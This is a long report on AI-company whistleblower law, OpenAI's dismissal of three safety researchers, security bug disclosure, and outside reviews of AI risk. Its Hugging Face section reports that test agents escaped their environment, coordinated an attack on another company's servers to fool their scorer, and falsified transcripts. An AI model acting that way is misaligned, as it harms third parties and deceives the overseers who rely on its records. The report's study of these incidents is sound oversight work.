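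Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups later urged the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, when the amendment was still only a proposal, Sayidali and colleagues thought it gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote. In October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their request has no legal force.

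The bill is unusually well suited to security concerns because it would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", defined as any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Employees would not have to argue that a catastrophe might follow. They could not sign away these rights, and a company could not require them to go through private arbitration before seeking relief from the Labor Department or a court.

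Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. For dangers that break no federal law, the bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by pointing to even a cosmetic response. The bill protects reports of security vulnerabilities separately, without that condition. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover staff of outside evaluators, protect unvested equity and visa status, and permit some public disclosures. Koch helped write both this analysis and the one by Sayidali and colleagues, and the two analyses come from overlapping groups of advocates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

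Another federal proposal could weaken state protections. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has its own section against retaliation. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, Californian staff's protection would depend on how strong the federal replacement was.

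### An engineer reports wide access to model weights

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco finds that 900 colleagues can copy the weights of an unreleased model, though only about 40 need to. She tells her manager, who says that tighter controls would slow the research. She then writes to California's attorney general, and the company fires her a month later. Her hypothetical complaint resembles the ones that OpenAI staff made about code and research.

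Her employer is a frontier developer if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is probably true of the leading companies' largest models. It is less clear whether she is covered herself. SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to weights that leads to injury or property damage. She has a strong claim to be covered if she manages access to the weights, but probably isn't covered if she builds features for a chatbot and happened to notice the permissions. This limit is odd, because the 860 people who can reach the weights without needing to are the most likely to notice that access is too wide.

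California's SB 53 lists who may receive an employee's disclosures. The list includes the employee's manager and the attorney general but not the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though the same law requires that office to accept incident reports from the public. A careful employee would therefore write to the attorney general first.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a qualifying danger or a breach of SB 53, though she does not have to be right. The danger is hard to establish because theft of weights is not itself one of the catastrophes. She would have to argue that someone could steal the model, remove its safeguards, and then get expert-level help from it with, for example, a biological weapon. It helps her that SB 53 expressly covers risks from storing a model. If the company's own tests had rated the model as dangerous in biology,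 those results would be her best evidence. The commercial value of the weights doesn't help, even if it exceeds $1 billion, because the damage must come from something the model does.

It is easier for her to compare the access list with the company's published framework. If the company promised to give access only to staff who need it, a list of 900 people is good evidence that it broke the promise. If it promised only "access controls", as OpenAI's framework does, it can say that any controls it has meet the promise. A vague framework makes the company harder to criticise and gives its staff less to report. Perversely, a company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

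If she meets these tests, the timing of her dismissal is useful evidence that her report contributed to it, but SB 53 does not presume this. The amendments from Gitau and colleagues would add such a presumption to the federal bill for any punishment within 90 days. In California she can ask a judge for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she is not a covered employee, section 1102.5 still protects her if she reports that the company broke its framework, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

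She should also be careful about which documents she sends. The federal trade-secret immunity applies if she sends them in confidence and solely to report a suspected breach of law. If her letter describes only a danger that breaks no law, it would not meet that condition, even though SB 53 might protect her from retaliation for sending it. This is another reason to put the suspected breach of the framework first.

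**If she were a contractor,** SB 53 would not protect her unless a court decided that she was legally an employee. Late amendments narrowed who the law covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Contractors can greatly affect security, as the Mythos Preview breach showed. She would still have the trade-secret immunity, and the federal bill would cover her. Even the bill might not protect an employee of an outside evaluator, because the AI company does not employ or pay them.

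**If she had already left the company,** her protection would depend on when she made the report. If she wrote to the attorney general while still employed, SB 53 would cover a later dismissal. If she first wrote after leaving, it is unclear whether she would count as an "employee". The federal bill explicitly includes former employees. This matters because people often speak more freely after they leave, and a company can still threaten their equity or enforce an old contract.

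**If she told a journalist instead,** neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the disclosure, and the trade-secret immunity would not apply. She might still be free to give a general opinion if she had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, but showing the reporter the access list would probably breach her confidentiality agreement. In an EU country, she would have a better case if she had first told the authorities and they had not responded in time. Giving the list to an outside safety organisation would carry a similar risk under SB 53. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals centred on alleged sharing with evaluators.

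If she worked in Dublin instead, the subject of her report would be easier to defend. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. She could report a suspected breach of that duty without predicting any deaths, and the Directive would cover her whether she was an employee, a contractor or a former employee.

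### The case against broad protection

A thief could use a good report about weak security to find the weaknesses. The report could leak from anyone who receives it, and the federal bill would protect reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices are not built to withstand foreign intelligence services. The danger is greatest with research secrets. SB 53 reduces this danger by exempting whistleblower reports from California's public-records law. It also requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on.

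This is a good argument for limiting who may receive confidential details, but a much weaker one for limiting who may report them, because a contractor's letter to the attorney general is no more likely to leak than an employee's. Broader protection would also do little to help spies, because sending secrets to a foreign government is not reporting to a permitted recipient.

A second worry is that staff could present a policy disagreement as a danger. The engineer and her manager might agree that 900 people can reach the weights and disagree only about whether faster research is worth the risk. A company cannot treat every reasonable disagreement of this kind as a legal matter. The federal bill is open to this misuse because it defines a security lapse so broadly. If RAND is right that the strongest states can defeat any company's current defences, almost every employee could truthfully report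 that someone "could potentially" steal the model. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file such a report first and make the dismissal harder to defend.

Congress could reduce this problem by requiring that the reported lapse be substantial or depart from the company's stated practice. Even under the present wording, an employee could win only if the report contributed to the dismissal, and a company that had documented the employee's poor work well could still prevail. But the company would have to pay to defend the lawsuit, and managers might keep a bad employee to avoid one. The proposed 90-day presumption would make them more likely to do so.

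SB 53 avoids most such disputes by setting a high threshold and covering few people, but that could lead to more leaks. It does not protect a contractor who reports wide access to model weights, whether to the attorney general or to a newspaper, but the newspaper can offer anonymity and public attention. If lawmakers want to keep secrets out of the press, they should make the confidential route safer for everyone who might otherwise call a reporter, including contractors, former staff and employees who don't work on safety.

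## Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers, and what followed?

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni say they talked to outsiders because it was their job, whereas the engineer in the last example went to a regulator because her manager would not act. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information but has not said how.

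Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records after the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing frontier development, an idea that 394 OpenAI employees endorsed in a petition, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

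Much of their work concerned monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other software can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Some model designs make the reasoning harder to read. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article, based on a leak, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The three researchers deny being the source and write that the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs.

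### The two accounts

OpenAI first said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October, the three published their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The next day, the company wrote on X that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once.

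| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A "pattern of misconduct" in handling research information | OpenAI cited contact with outside organisations to two of them and access to an executive's email to the third |
| State of the rules | Clear | Still developing during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Work with outside evaluators | The misconduct went beyond it | Within their jobs and the norms of the time |
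| Part played by their safety views | None | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff remain free to raise concerns | Former colleagues are afraid to speak |

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which messages were at fault, and he received nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

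Balesni says OpenAI complained in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to the letter, he discussed his cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that IT failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

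Wang's account should be the easiest of the three to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive would both be dated. If her account is correct and complete, firing her was a harsh response to an accident that the IT department could have prevented. But OpenAI says there was more to it. Its statement that the three broke policies "more than once" could mean that each of them did so repeatedly, or only that there was more than one violation among the three.

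The letter is more cautious than the researchers' posts on X. Balesni's post called the firings "pretextual", while the letter expresses worry that OpenAI's norms are shifting and doesn't directly accuse the company of retaliation. The letter is also consistent with an honest disagreement about what was confidential. Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they stood, but he could still have broken one. Balesni removed details he considered sensitive, but a colleague might have judged differently. OpenAI and Aschenbrenner had a similar disagreement in 2024 over the document he shared with outside researchers.

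OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear and the researchers' claim that they were unsettled could both be true. OpenAI may have had a clear rule against sharing research secrets but no settled rule on what its contact could tell an evaluator during an investigation the letter calls "without precedent". If so, it applied the general rule to work that needed a more specific one.

#### Was it retaliation?

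The timing fits several explanations. METR published its report in late August, and The Information's article followed soon after. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites CNBC as reporting that all three researchers posted on X in September, either in support of pacing or about safety concerns. A company that wanted to punish its critics might well have acted at the end of that month.

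The timing could also fit a search for a leaker. OpenAI would probably have started with people who knew about monitorability and talked to outsiders, and searching their communications could have turned up unrelated problems. That would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once for such different conduct. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not publicly said what prompted its investigation.

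Support for pacing seems an unlikely reason by itself, since hundreds of colleagues had signed the same petition. But firing a few people could be enough to frighten the rest, and Wang was unusually closely associated with the idea. The three had also recently raised safety concerns, but this proves little, because almost anyone on OpenAI's safety teams will have done so as part of the job.

Korbak's account is the most troubling for OpenAI. If METR was the only subject raised when OpenAI fired him, either his managers did not tell him about the other violations or the case against him was mainly about METR. OpenAI has publicly said the misconduct went further, but Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR.

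### What remains private

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or the circumstances of their dismissal. The company has not disclosed what information they allegedly mishandled. The researchers have not published their messages to METR, the documents Balesni edited or Wang's requests to IT.

Both sides have reasons to withhold details. A company that publicly describes an employee's misconduct may be sued, and OpenAI might also have to reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. The researchers could hardly publish their messages to prove them harmless, because if OpenAI considers the messages confidential, publishing them would give it a new complaint.

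This does not explain why OpenAI would tell Korbak so little in private, since a letter to him listing the messages and the rules they broke would reveal nothing to the public. Balesni has invited the company to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

METR has its own copy of whatever Korbak sent it, so it could say whether the messages looked unusual for an investigation of this kind, though not whether OpenAI had authorised Korbak to send a particular detail. It declined to comment to NPR. METR depends on AI companies for access to their records and may not want to take sides in a dispute with one of them.

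The researchers also wrote that they had heard rumours about "a shared board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe the assumption behind it is mistaken. If colleagues think the three passed a board memo to outsiders, they will judge the dismissals very differently than if they think Korbak was merely too frank with METR.

### Why evaluators need contact that can look like a leak

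An outside evaluator investigating an incident does not know which records exist. Suppose METR received logs and wanted to know why OpenAI's monitoring had missed an agent's actions. The logs might show that no alert went off, but only someone who knows the system could add that the team had switched off one monitor a week earlier, or that other logs would answer the question better. The evaluator needs to ask such a person follow-up questions and get answers that the company has not edited first.

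Those same answers may contain research secrets. If the monitor failed because a new training method had made the model's reasoning harder to read, an evaluator would need to know something about the method to understand the failure. A competitor would want to know about it too. Korbak had been working on why monitorability fell in Astra-class models, so he probably knew such secrets. Even a short, helpful reply to an evaluator could reveal one.

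OpenAI could have its lawyers review every answer. That would protect its secrets better, but it would slow the investigation and let the company remove embarrassing facts along with confidential ones. An evaluator might never learn that a second set of logs existed, and so wouldn't know to ask for it.

Clear rules would remove some of this conflict. Before an investigation starts, the company could list the subjects its contact may discuss freely and those that need approval, and name a person who must decide doubtful cases within a day. The evaluator could sign a confidentiality agreement covering both groups of subjects. The contact could then answer a question about the switched-off monitor without anyone later calling it a leak, though the company could fairly complain if they described the training method without approval. The letter to OpenAI includes a similar request, for a clear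 statement of how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

Rules of this kind would have helped Balesni less. He was trying to persuade several companies to make commitments about future models, and such talks rarely stay within a list written beforehand. He relied instead on his understanding that senior people supported the work. Such informal support is useful while it lasts, but an employee may find it hard to prove later that it covered a particular conversation or document.

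### The claimed chilling effect

The researchers say that the firings, and the way OpenAI talked about them, have made their former colleagues afraid to work as they did before. Wang said that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

The public evidence for this is thin so far. It comes mainly from the three fired researchers, who may have heard it from friends at the company but have not named any of them. Naming them would probably expose them to the risk the researchers describe. Five unnamed people described OpenAI's security problems to Reuters for a report a month later, so the firings did not silence everyone. But some of Reuters's sources had already left the company, and staff who are afraid to raise a problem openly may be more inclined to call a reporter.

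It is also unclear how open OpenAI was before. The letter describes a company where people could disagree openly and consult independent experts. But Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo had already complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the letter's complaint is about collaboration rather than publication.

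Staff may also connect these firings with earlier ones. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". She may have been thinking of Aschenbrenner, or of Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026. Beiermeister had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI accused each of them of misconduct, and outsiders cannot check the charges. An employee who knows only this much might reasonably become more careful.

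The chilling effect doesn't depend on whether the researchers are innocent. Even an OpenAI employee who assumes the company had good reasons to fire Korbak doesn't know which of his messages broke the rules, so she can't tell whether her own reply to METR would. A full answer would mostly benefit other people, but any punishment would fall on her, so she will probably write a shorter reply or send the question to a lawyer.

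OpenAI would want some of this caution. If the three did mishandle secrets, their colleagues should be more careful. But unless employees know what the misconduct was, they can't avoid it specifically, and they may avoid useful conversations too.

OpenAI could measure much of this itself, partly through the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff raised 30 concerns under their own names and 5 anonymously in the quarter before the firings, then 15 and 20 in the quarter after. The total would still be 35, but the shift toward anonymity would be good evidence of fear. A fall in the total would be harder to interpret because there might be fewer problems to report. An anonymous staff survey would also help, and METR could compare how quickly and fully its contacts answered before and after October.

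OpenAI tried to reassure people. On 7 October, the day before the letter became public, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The research leader also wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, so the company's leaders had presumably seen it by then. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that monitorability was important.

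Staff who believe these assurances need not fear that OpenAI will punish criticism, but the assurances are much less help to an employee who wants to know what she may tell METR. When TechCrunch asked how the company protects people who raise safety concerns, it did not directly answer. A page of examples showing what staff may and may not share would probably have reassured them more than a second promise not to retaliate, and OpenAI could have written it without discussing the three researchers.

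### Would the law have protected them?

Whistleblower law probably did not protect what Korbak told METR. He has a good claim to be a covered employee under SB 53 because he worked on the risks of OpenAI's models, but the law does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator, even one the company invited to investigate. He would have had a much better case if he had sent the same facts to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law and the federal trade-secret immunity also do not cover disclosures to evaluators.

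Korbak was answering questions as OpenAI's representative, and by his own account he was not blowing the whistle in the usual sense. Legislators wrote these whistleblower laws for people who report a danger or a breach, and gave less thought to employees whose ordinary work is telling outsiders about problems. In 2024, the Right to Warn letter asked companies to let staff take concerns to an independent expert organisation. A law based on that principle could have covered some conversations with METR, depending on the law's definition of a concern.

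The researchers might have a stronger case based on what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed monitorability with executives and board members. If he told a superior about a specific and substantial danger, rather than arguing for better policy in general, SB 53 could protect that report. OpenAI would then probably have to produce the findings it has kept private to meet its burden of proof. Wang would need to have made a similar report earlier, because opening an email by accident is not a disclosure. SB 53 does not protect the September posts on X because it does not cover disclosures to the public.

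The three published the letter about a week after their dismissal. OpenAI's 2024 change to its exit papers may have helped them, because under the old papers they could have lost their vested equity for publishing it.

As far as Bot Mutiny could establish, no outside review had tested either account by 11 October. The dispute does not appear to have led to a public lawsuit or an official finding by early December 2026. Employment claims often take months to prepare, and the two sides could settle privately, in which case the investigation's findings might never become public.

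## What can outside researchers test, and do companies act on their findings?

METR could question OpenAI's staff because the company had invited it in. Most outsiders who test AI companies' security are uninvited, so they test what anyone can reach, such as websites, login systems and apps. They can't see how a company stores its model weights or monitors its experimental agents. An invited assessor may see some of this, but only on terms the company accepts.

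### How researchers report a flaw

If a researcher publishes a security flaw at once, criminals can use it before the owner fixes it. If she tells only the owner, the owner may never get round to fixing it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise, and it usually goes like this:

1. The researcher confirms that the flaw is real. She does no more than she needs to prove it, and avoids reading other people's data.
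2. She reports it privately. OpenAI lists a reporting page on Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes for others, and an email address.
3. The company reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and passes it to engineers who can fix it.
4. The two sides settle when she may publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
5. If the flaw lies in another company's software, she tells that company too, because its other customers are also exposed.
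6. She publishes once there is a fix, or when the deadline passes without one.

The deadline gives her most of her leverage. Many companies also offer a bug bounty, which pays researchers for valid reports, with larger payments for more severe flaws. The bounty programme's scope lists the systems they may test.

### Two flaws in OpenAI's systems

The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's main code repository later published a timeline in *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026). By their account, they gained control of the company's community forum early on Saturday 25 July 2026 and filed a report within about five hours. That afternoon they entered several employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to internal code. They proposed one harmless change to the code as proof, added it to their report and stopped.

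OpenAI confirmed a fix that night, about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse, which makes the forum software, had its own fix ready by Monday and published a warning to its customers on Tuesday. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September, and they published their account on 13 September.

Before the fix, an attacker could have taken over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in to the forum. OpenAI employees had connected other services to their accounts, so an attacker could also have reached their email and Slack messages. The researchers demonstrated access to the code but not to the messages. OpenAI asked them to remove the link to their proposed change, which is decent evidence that the change was real.

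In an article reprinted by Business Standard, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had initially disregarded researchers who contacted it about such flaws. A detailed Chinese retelling of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that OpenAI at first questioned Hacktron's methods. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote scornfully in a shared Slack channel about the lengths the researchers had gone to, but later apologised.

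OpenAI fixed the flaw on the same Saturday, so "disregarded" is a poor description. Jaiswal and colleagues thank the company for its speed and attention to detail. The quarrel seems to have been about the researchers' conduct, and OpenAI had some grounds for complaint. Its bounty rules excluded the forum, and the researchers went into employees' accounts after they had filed a report. But entering those accounts turned a plausible claim into one that nobody could dispute. Hacktron also sells security services, so both a dramatic demonstration and a friendly write-up are good for its business.

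In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac. Malicious software already on the computer could have taken over the app, read its chat logs and run commands that seemed to come from OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026). Loupia's *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* (2026) reports that it could also have used the user's browser sessions. The attacker first needed access to each victim's machine, so the flaw was a serious risk to individual users but not a way into OpenAI.

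Patrick Wardle of Objective-See said the report sat in the official bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded promptly. OpenAI acknowledged the fix in its change log on 25 September, without giving details. It paid $500, which Wardle thought low for such a severe flaw.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes every report seriously and acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers raise. He also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve its security practices faster. Hacktron's dates support the claim of immediate action, but Wardle's account contradicts it. Both teams had friends at OpenAI and wrote to them directly, so neither case shows how quickly OpenAI would respond to a stranger's report.

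### Why a good report can wait

AI has made flaws easier to find, and Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models in its work. But people can also use AI to produce worthless reports with little effort. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, describes machine-generated reports overloading security teams and bounty programmes, with Apple as the main example.

Suppose a programme gets 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them real, and each report takes half an hour to check. Finding those 20 flaws takes 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs. If the company has only one reviewer, the queue grows every month and a real flaw can sit in it for weeks. A researcher who knows an employee can skip the queue. A backlog like this may explain Wardle's wait, but it is a weak excuse for a company of OpenAI's size, which could hire more reviewers or read reports from people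 with a good record first.

In early November, OpenAI raised its top bounty for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 and added bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The new maximum is more than 26 times what Hacktron received for a route to internal code, although the exclusion of the forum may have reduced that payment. A higher maximum should attract better researchers, but it will probably also attract more low-quality reports, and it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the reports.

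OpenAI also announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will join OpenAI staff in using the company's models to attack its defences. The researchers may be able to test systems that bounty hunters can't reach. But they will be working for OpenAI's security team, and the announcement is about strengthening defences rather than publishing their findings.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

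Researchers who test systems uninvited take a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw and in a way designed to avoid harm. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. A company can offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish research that meets certain conditions.

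Companies can make their own promises, but these usually cover only the systems within a programme's scope. OpenAI had excluded the forum that Hacktron tested from its programme, and it could hardly have given permission on behalf of Discourse, which hosted the forum. An attacker would have gone through the forum anyway. A narrow scope protects a company's suppliers from unwanted testing, but it also steers honest researchers away from some of the routes a thief would use.

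Researchers who test the models themselves also risk losing their accounts. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help, which breaks the company's terms of use and looks like misuse. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules, and under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and other colleagues, 2025) also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI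 models and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it affects. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so reporting it to only one company leaves the other models vulnerable.

Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a company that sees an account asking detailed questions about pathogens can't safely wait to see whether the user publishes a paper. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let an independent body, such as a university, decide who gets research access, and offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they suspend. This would work well for academics with a planned study, but it would be less help to someone who finds a problem by chance, or to researchers like Hacktron's, who have no university to vouch for them.

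A safe harbour would also protect researchers only when they test what they can already access, so it would not have let anyone examine OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, escaped the test environment and together broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

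Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done, and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and its staff answered questions and collected data they asked for. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

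They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. After OpenAI's first disclosure in July, The Decoder had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the solutions to a test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. Checking that every task was possible might have removed much of their main reason for breaking in, whereas guarding the answers better would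 not have removed it.

At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But later investigators will also depend on transcripts, and agents that are better at tampering with them could mislead everyone who reads them.

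#### What the investigators did not examine

The investigation had narrow limits, which the investigators stated clearly. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising the company rather than reporting to the public.

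To read all 70,000 messages in six days, three people working eight hours a day would also each have had to read about eight messages a minute, with no time left for transcripts. They used AI to sort the messages, and they warn that it was unreliable at telling some kinds of cheating apart and that their reconstructed times and counts may be slightly off. These errors probably don't matter much to the main findings, since the attack would be just as worrying whether it involved 600 agents or 800.

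The investigation's narrow scope matters more. It examined the agents' behaviour, but the two employees who had emailed executives before the incident were worried about how OpenAI monitored its tests. It can't show whether executives had good reason to go ahead, or who decided which safeguards were enough. No one from METR or Redwood assessed the new safeguards either. In September, OpenAI disclosed that recently added protections had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a later review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. Also in September, a separate group of engineers and researchers reported new details of the July attack, including attempts by the agents to send messages to Anthropic's Claude.

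### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in a report that the risk from its models is low, and METR mainly judges whether that argument holds up rather than investigating for itself. Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 covers risks from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), from the automation of research, and from chemical and biological weapons.

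On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

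METR can accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject much of its argument without contradiction. METR was most convinced by the model's limited capabilities, but that reason gets weaker with every release as Anthropic builds more capable models. To reach the same conclusion about a much stronger model, Anthropic would need better evidence about its safeguards or the model's goals.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose the public version accurately describes eight incidents, all of which the company's monitors caught, and a withheld passage describes four more that they missed. The public would think the monitors caught everything, while METR would know they missed a third.

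Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, but the public can't judge those reasons. METR had seen the examples and was able to say that the omissions mattered, which the public would not otherwise have learned.

Earlier reviews offer some evidence that Anthropic responds to outside reviewers. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version, dated 11 February, of the company's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and METR again expected Anthropic to update the public version.

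The order of events suggests that METR's comments led to at least some of these revisions. But improving a report is easier than improving monitoring, and revised wording doesn't show that any safeguard changed. To Anthropic's credit, it gave METR access again after such a critical review in May.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI published its usual terms for outside assessors, with contract excerpts, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

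| | Uninvited researchers | Assessors on OpenAI's 2025 terms | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Systems and products open to the public | Models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Over a thousand internal transcripts, and staff who answered questions |
| Scope | Their own choice, though bounties and legal promises cover only listed systems | Areas arranged with OpenAI, using the assessors' own methods | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
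| Payment | A bounty, if the company grants one | Offered to all | None |
| Control over publication | None, unless they accept a programme's conditions | OpenAI must approve in writing | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the authors could say whether anything important was missing |

Payment is probably the least important of these differences. A paid assessor may hesitate to annoy a client, but even an unpaid one needs the company's permission to come back. METR's policy of refusing payment for such assessments therefore removes only one reason to be lenient. Its blunt reviews of Anthropic are better evidence of its independence than its funding is.

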